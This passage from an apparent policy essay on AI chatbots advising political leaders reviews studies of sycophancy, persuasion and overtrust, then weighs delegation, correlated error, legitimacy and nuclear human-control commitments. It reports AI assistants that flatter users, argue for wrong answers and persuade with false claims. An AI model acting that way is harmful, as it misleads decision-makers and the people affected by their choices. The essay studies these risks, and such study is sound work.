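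In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied experience with AI instead of profession. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, and those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A prime minister who has used a chatbot for a few months might therefore be more likely to overtrust it than one who has never tried it. This is only a reasonable guess, because the participants were members of the public and identifying an aircraft has a right answer.

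### When a flattering adviser brings people closer together

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and many researchers expect this to make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American adults. Each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, investing money, or judging a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

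The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's first leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in every task. Yet it moved people away from their first leanings. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who first leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

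This is probably because even a flattering answer contains information. A chatbot that gives six reasons for a plan and four against it still gives the user four objections, which people are more likely to have overlooked than the reasons in favor. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by telling it to help participants feel confident in their first leaning. The share of its considerations that supported that leaning rose to 77%, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. This version also raised people's certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did, although it seems to have reduced their errors less. A leader who feels surer after talking to a chatbot therefore can't take that as a sign that the advice was good.

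Participants had only just formed their first leanings, and nobody outside the experiment would hold them to these. A president who has defended a policy for months has much more reason to ignore the four objections. The researchers also wrote the participants' first message to the chatbot, which described the problem. A leader who writes her own may leave out the facts that count against a plan.

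### Better ratings, same donations

People may think much more highly of AI advice than its effects justify. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the question with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as the human advisers.

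Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. They also noticed that it was more sycophantic, but this did not put them off. The more sycophantic an adviser seemed, whether ChatGPT or human, the less manipulative participants thought it was.

People promised to donate an average of about £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without any advice. These gaps were small enough to be due to chance. With roughly 140 decision-makers in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of a few pounds, but not a large one.

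One reason is that both kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts. When they suggested a sum, ChatGPT averaged £36.70 and the human advisers £35.90. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, outside any conversation with a participant, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adjusted to what people seemed willing to give. A government that tests a model with standard questions could therefore learn little about what the model will tell a prime minister who has hinted at what she wants.

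### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Users can correct for a bad adviser only if they notice that it is bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they notice. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

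The results depended on whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. When they did, they trusted the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Despite this difference, Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were about equally persuasive.

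Participants had little knowledge of the subject. In a trial run with other students, people got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Leaders are often in the same position when they ask about a foreign government's intentions. Participants also started with a lot of trust in the assistant, which fell when they saw it make mistakes but did not grow much when it was right. In another of the four experiments, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Across the conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. People who enjoy difficult thinking resisted best.

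Leaders rarely get such regular feedback. Donald Trump saw one of Grok's forecasts about Venezuela apparently come true. Many leaders get even less feedback, because they ask about plans they then abandon or threats that never arrive.

Frequent use can also change what people think of a chatbot, whether or not they learn how accurate it is. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships every day for five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026). How competent and useful they found the model depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Google sells chatbots, so it has an interest in this subject, but the result isn't especially favorable to its product.

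### AI against debating champions

The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI can deliberately change people's minds. In the study, 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for around 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again.

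The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. They chose the proposals, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' ratings by 8.3 points on average compared with a conversation about something non-political. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had outperformed them, but they improved only slightly and AI was still more persuasive.

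The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. The AI normally replied in less than a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restrictions also cut the number of checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's opinions moved.

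False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This agrees with the experiment on assistants that were always wrong. Knowing more about an issue gave participants only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 points among better informed ones.

AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p compared with a conversation about something else, while AI raised it by about 21p.

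Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants got a second chance to give, about four and a half months later. This is a serious limit for an election campaign but much less of one for a leader's decision, because a leader can act within hours of being persuaded.

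### How all these results can be true

The experiments gave AI very different jobs.

| Study | What the AI had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Discuss a choice like an ordinary chatbot | People's choices moved closer together |
| Maier and colleagues | Advise on a donation, with no instruction to persuade | People rated it above human advisers but gave about the same |
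| Jones and colleagues | Argue for a right or wrong answer | People noticed which assistants were bad only if they got feedback |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade people to adopt a view or donate | It beat human experts |

The same technology could easily produce the results of both donation studies, although they look the most contradictory. In the lottery study, ChatGPT had no target and adjusted its suggestions to each person. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers told the AI to increase donations and specified which kind of information to use. For a leader, the important question is who wrote the chatbot's instructions and what they wanted, since an owner or an official can give it a target that the leader never sees.

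The results on accuracy are also compatible, because people seem to shift their views towards information that sounds relevant, whether or not it is true. This helped them when an ordinary chatbot gave mostly sound considerations and misled them when researchers told it to argue for falsehoods. The same explanation fits flattery, which may make people more receptive to an adviser who wants to change their minds. An adviser who uses flattery only to confirm their first idea gives them less reason to reconsider.

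The lottery study also shows that people can find an adviser rational and convincing and still do roughly what they would have done without the advice. Leaders' praise for chatbots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots influence their decisions.

### What is likely to carry over to leaders

None of the four chatbot studies in the table recruited heads of government or ministers. The stakes for each participant were a few pounds or dollars, or a small chance of £97. Participants also decided alone, without civil servants, party colleagues or a hostile press.

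Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, note that researchers have hardly examined whether politicians can rely on commercial AI models in their daily work. Their own study tested the models but not how politicians use their advice. They gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and compared the reasons the models suggested with the official ones. Another AI model rated how closely the two matched, and the best three models scored above 4.6 out of 5. The models did well on routine proposals, such as those that put European Union directives into Romanian law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. A legislator who had come to trust a model on routine bills might not notice when it invented reasons for an unusual one.

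The finding that people cannot recognise a bad adviser without feedback is the most likely to apply to leaders, because it does not depend on small stakes or on participants being students. A prime minister has no special ability to tell a true claim about a foreign army from a false one, and she may wait years to learn the answer. Her staff can check facts before she acts, which gives her a kind of feedback the participants lacked, but only if she asks them to check and the claim can be verified.

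The findings about human advice should also carry over fairly well, because they come from people in office. Presidents' decisions varied with their advisers' views, and cities mostly used evidence that fitted into something they were already doing. Whether AI advice works the same way is less certain, but nothing in the chatbot experiments suggests that it wouldn't influence leaders.

AI's lead over human persuaders probably will not be the same size when the audience is political leaders. Leaders hear from people who disagree with one another, and they often read an aide's short note rather than instant 300-word replies. The experiment that slowed the AI down suggests that such a note would remove much of the AI's advantage. But the aide may have been persuaded during a long conversation with the chatbot before writing the note.

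The hardest question is whether an ordinary chatbot would make leaders more moderate. The moderating effect appeared across many kinds of task, which is some reason to expect it in leaders too. But it depends on people taking objections seriously, and the Danish politicians who got more evidence relied more on their existing views. It also requires a leader to consult the chatbot while she is still undecided. Lee Jae Myung had already wanted the agency chiefs to attend Cabinet meetings for months when he posted Gemini's answer on the subject.

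## Does the scale of possible harm change what a leader may delegate?

Participants in the chatbot experiments had very little at stake, whereas a prime minister who follows bad advice about a nuclear alarm or a new virus could cause millions of deaths. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, expects that the more consequential a decision is, the more strongly people will resist leaving it to machines alone (Brenner, 2026, in *Myth of the AI Oracle*). He is probably right about how people feel, but that doesn't settle whether greater possible harm justifies a stricter rule on what leaders may delegate.

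### The argument from scale

An obvious defence of AI advice is that leaders have always trusted advisers they could not check. The argument from scale answers this defence in four steps:

1. Earlier leaders did trust such advisers, but their worst mistakes did limited damage, and other people survived to learn from them.
2. A modern mistake with nuclear weapons or a pandemic can kill millions of people, and nobody can undo it.
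3. The larger and more permanent the possible harm, the more evidence a leader needs before giving an adviser real authority.
4. Nobody has such evidence for AI advisers, so leaders should keep the gravest decisions to themselves.

The last step leaves out the mistakes leaders make on their own. Suppose a president misreads one crisis in 50 without help and one in 100 with an AI adviser, and each misreading kills ten million people. Refusing the advice would then cause an average of 100,000 more deaths per crisis. If each misreading killed only ten people, refusing it would cause an average of one more death in every ten crises. Higher stakes therefore increase both the benefit of a good adviser and the harm from a bad one, so the case for using an adviser depends on whether it reduces the leader's errors.

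Brenner's examples support this reply as much as they support his caution. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had no offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner warns that an AI system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake. But people made this mistake, and his other cases, such as Pearl Harbor and Egypt's attack across the Suez Canal in 1973, are human failures too.

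A better version of the argument is that leaders have the least evidence of an adviser's reliability in the decisions where they most need it. An adviser that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake, so it takes thousands of cases to show that errors are rarer than this. A weather service can collect that many in a few years, but there have been only a handful of nuclear crises. Simulated crises may not make up for the shortage, because AI models can behave quite differently in them when researchers change the scoring or the story. No human adviser has a long record in nuclear crises either, but leaders can draw on centuries of experience of how generals and ministers go wrong.

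Greater stakes also make checking advice more worthwhile. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the benefit of checking an adviser rises in proportion to the value of the best option. If that value is a thousand times larger, so is the benefit, while an afternoon of an expert's time costs the same. This supports a duty to check advice about war more thoroughly than advice about podcasts, but not a ban on asking for advice about war.

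The first step is open to a historical objection. In about 150 BC, Carthage, a city in what is now Tunisia, broke a treaty with Rome by going to war with a neighbour. Rome used this as a pretext to attack, and in 146 BC it destroyed the city and enslaved the survivors. For the Carthaginians, the consequences of breaking the treaty were as complete and permanent as those of any nuclear war. Ancient and modern errors therefore differ only in degree.

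A difference of degree can still justify a different rule. The fall of Carthage left most of the Mediterranean world intact, while a large nuclear war could kill people on every continent, including in countries that had no part in the decision. Leaders also have much less time to correct a mistake. Carthage held out for about three years, but Soviet leaders in 1983 thought they might soon have only eight minutes' warning of an attack.

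### How likely a warning must be before a leader acts

A leader who waits for certainty may act too late, and one who acts on every warning will do a lot of needless harm. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that action would have prevented. If the warning has a probability *p* of being true, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives the rule:

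act if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the threshold changes.

| Response to a warning | *F* | *M* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order extra vaccine | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Move bombers to safer airfields | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Launch nuclear missiles before the enemy's arrive | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If both are a million times larger, the threshold stays the same, so a decision that could kill millions does not automatically require more certainty than one that could kill a dozen. The threshold for a nuclear launch is high because launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while launching during a real attack would achieve comparatively little. A launch cannot stop missiles already in flight, so *M* is only what it might add to deterrence or save of the country's own weapons.

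Warnings of rare events are also much less reliable than they sound. A warning system might detect 99% of real attacks and give a false alarm in 1% of the periods without an attack. If attacks occur in one period in 1,000, then 100,000 periods would contain 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 periods, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms would be real.

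A 9% probability is just below the threshold for moving the bombers and far below the threshold for launching. A second alarm from an equally good, independent system would raise the probability to about 91%. If the second system used the same faulty data, the probability would stay at 9%. In 1983 Petrov had little to compare his satellite alarm with, so his doubts about it were especially important.

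The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If leaders already think there is a one in ten chance of an attack, the same alarm raises that probability to about 92%. An adviser can therefore influence a launch decision long before anyone sees an alarm. This was a danger of RYAN's alarmist reports. A chatbot that gave a president exaggerated briefings for six months could have the same effect, even if he never consulted it on the night of the alarm.

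### When ten governments use one model

If one government gets bad advice, others may notice the mistake or help repair the damage. They are less likely to do so if they all depend on the same AI model and make the same mistake, a problem known as correlated error. The table compares ten governments whose advisers are each wrong 1% of the time.

| | Ten independent advisers | One shared model that always gives the same answer |
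|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one government is wrong | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |
| Average number of governments that are wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Correlated error is most harmful when governments need one another as a backup. If ten governments all wrongly decide that a new virus is mild, none will have spare tests or ventilators to lend, and none will have a successful response for the others to copy. If only one made that mistake and the other nine had prepared, it would do much less harm.

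Whether governments share an AI model matters little when each mistake stays within its own country. If they use AI to forecast how many teachers they will need, the average number of bad forecasts is the same whether they share one model or use separate ones. Sharing a model can even be safer when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If any one of ten nuclear powers could start a world war by misreading an alarm, and each adviser had a 1% chance of misreading one, the chance that at least one power did so would be 9.6% with independent advisers and 1% with a single shared model.

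Neither column is realistic. Governments would ask a shared model different questions and give it different secret information, and a model can give contradictory answers even to the same question, as the nuclear benchmark showed. But if even a tenth of each government's errors came from a flaw in the shared model, all ten governments would fail together about once in 1,000 decisions, still vastly more often than if their advisers were independent.

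Human advisers are not fully independent either. Before the 2003 war, American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, known as Curveball, whom German intelligence had interviewed. Buying models from different companies would reduce the danger, but probably by less than it seems, because their training texts overlap. Brenner expects competing AI systems to disagree, and warns that if they produced a consensus within a government, that consensus would make a surprise more likely. A leader who hears the same forecast from four systems should find out whether they used the same reports.

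### The right to a decision-maker who can give reasons

A second argument against delegation applies even when little is at stake. A family that loses its housing benefit can reasonably ask who made the decision, why, and how to vote that person out.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) develops this argument for algorithms in government. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of government, even if the decisions are good.

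Danaher models this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by the best informed. Estlund holds that even if experts would decide better than everyone else, the people they rule are entitled to a justification they can understand. Danaher thinks software is even less likely than experts to provide one. He gives the example of Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Workers understand that this saves room, but they cannot find anything without the software. He fears citizens could end up in the same position with their government.

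Danaher thinks people should be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to, for example, pick out likely tax evaders. He thinks it is too little for them to know only that the program does this, but he does not require every citizen to read the code.

Better decisions also matter to citizens. Danaher accepts that software could help an understaffed tax office find evaders, and might be fairer than prejudiced officials if programmers took care not to build in the same prejudices. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property through incompetent decisions. If a model had proved much better than ministers at predicting famines, a government that ignored it would wrong the people who starved.

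Another reply is that opacity is wrong only because of what it leads to, such as a refusal that nobody can appeal. A government could then fix the problem by giving reasons and hearing appeals, without making its software fully understandable. The argument is fairly convincing for housing benefit, but less so for a decision to go to war, because people killed in the war cannot appeal.

Citizens already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, such as the economists behind a budget. Danaher regards this as a compromise that governments should improve on if they can. His argument is mainly about programs that search large data sets for patterns, while a chatbot can explain its recommendation in plain language. The explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but a leader can check the reasons and, if they are good, defend them as her own. Citizens mostly need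 to know why their prime minister made a decision, which they can know without understanding how her adviser works.

### What a human signature is worth

Many governments promise that a human will always make the final decision. This meets half of the demand, because voters can remove the person who signed, but it does not ensure that this person can give reasons for the decision. The prime minister with the sanctions list could hardly explain why most of the companies were on it.

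Danaher gives two reasons to doubt that human review solves the problem. The reviewer may be unable to understand how the software works, and even if she can, ordinary citizens will still depend on experts like her to explain it. The second reason is weaker for elected leaders, since citizens can at least replace them.

The wording of a legal safeguard can also let officials comply in form only. A European directive of 1995 gave people the right not to be subject to important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the data protection law that replaced it in 2018 kept a similar right. If an official approves hundreds of automated recommendations a day without reading them, the process might no longer count as "solely" automated, even though she has decided nothing. Courts and regulators therefore have reason to require more than her approval. The Business Times points out that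 the technology industry promises human judgement will remain essential but neglects to mention that AI can sway that judgement.

A reasonable test is to ask the person who signed why she chose this option, what the best evidence against it was, and what would have changed her mind. If she can answer without consulting the software again, her signature reflects her own judgment. The public can ask these questions only if it knows about the adviser. South Korea's Constitutional Court stressed this point when it removed President Park Geun-hye, who had hidden Choi Soon-sil's role.

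Insisting on reasons can make decisions less accurate. Danaher cites evidence from chess in the early 2010s, when the best teams of people and computers were not the ones with the strongest human players, who tended to overrule the computer too often. A minister who rejects every recommendation she cannot explain might likewise do worse than one who defers. The loss of accuracy is worth accepting when people disagree about aims, such as how many jobs to risk to prevent a death, because no adviser can settle this for them. It is harder to justify on a narrow factual question, such as which of two ships is carrying weapons.

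### Predictions and power

In *Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz raises a different concern, about who controls the forecasts. According to Penguin's summary, she argues that the main promise of prediction is power over other people rather than knowledge of the future. The book covers predictions from the oracle bones of ancient China to modern algorithms. An admiring review in Publishers Weekly reports her view that algorithmic decisions, including missile strikes, express cultural and personal desires just as older prophecies did.

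This warning is useful for judging advisers with something to gain. Grok's owner was in the room when Donald Trump questioned the chatbot about Venezuela, and Delphi had good reason to please the kings who sent it gold. Leaders should ask who benefits if they believe a forecast, but the answer does not show whether the forecast is right. Ferguson wanted faster action against Covid-19 in March 2020, and he was right that infections were growing quickly.

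Véliz also argues that predictions about people tend to fulfil themselves. If a leader hears that a neighbouring country will attack and mobilises, for example, the neighbour may attack because of the mobilisation. But predictions can also prevent what they describe, as when people stay at home after reading how many could die in an epidemic. A safer claim is that forecasts about people can change how they act, and that the direction of the change depends on who hears the forecast and what they want.

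Véliz's book starts from the claim that statements about the future are not factual, which in philosophy means that they are not yet true or false. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. This shows that the claim is too broad, but it does not help a leader much, because leaders ask intelligence services about events rather than arithmetic. Even if "they will attack on Tuesday" is neither true nor false on Monday, the leader can still compare many such forecasts with what happened and see which adviser did best.

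Véliz's political argument is strongest when governments predict what their own citizens will do. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics The Perils of AI Predictions*, she links prediction to surveillance and says there is no democracy unless citizens have "agency over their own lives". A program that flags a family as likely to commit benefit fraud directly affects that family's freedom. Her argument applies less to a forecast of Venezuelan public opinion, where the more ordinary problem is whether the president should believe it.

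### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have publicly accepted a stricter rule for machines in decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included a similar statement.

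The statement is a political commitment, without inspections or penalties, and Biden left office nine weeks after it was made. The month after the statement, Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act, as a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy concerns what happens after the president decides. American law does not require a president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike, nor does it stop him from consulting a chatbot.

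The United Nations General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems will not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

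| Commitment | What must stay under human control | Does it cover advice to the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Congress, 2024 | The actions that carry out the president's decision | No |
| France and the United Kingdom, as quoted by the UN | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if the advice is critical |
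| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Only if it comes through those systems |

A president who asked a chatbot whether an attack had begun, believed the answer and ordered a launch himself would comply with the statement by Biden and Xi. The British and French wording is better because it also covers the information that reaches a leader. But it requires human involvement without excluding AI, so an analyst who passed on a chatbot's mistake might satisfy it.

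The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. At the committee stage, the opponents included France, Israel and North Korea (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*) and the United States (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

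A nuclear power could withhold support from the resolution and still accept human control over the launch of its weapons. It might object that the resolution covers whole communication systems, not just the final decision, or that it describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. India, which did not support the resolution, told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)).

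The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026, but the United States has resisted wider UN discussion of military AI. In 2025 its delegation objected to a separate resolution on military AI in general, warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", the Arms Control Association reports. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. It led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). In October, the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to debate military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

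Governments have been even less willing to accept limits on autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. In November 2026 a UN conference on conventional weapons ended with only a promise of further talks on possible rules within two years. About 100 countries had supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

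The contrast fits the argument from scale, since a single drone kills far fewer people than a nuclear warhead. But the difference in what leaders would give up by making each promise probably explains at least as much. Leaders who control nuclear weapons have strong reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves, so they give up little by promising to do it. A promise to keep a person in charge of every drone could put an army at a disadvantage against an enemy who jams its radio links.
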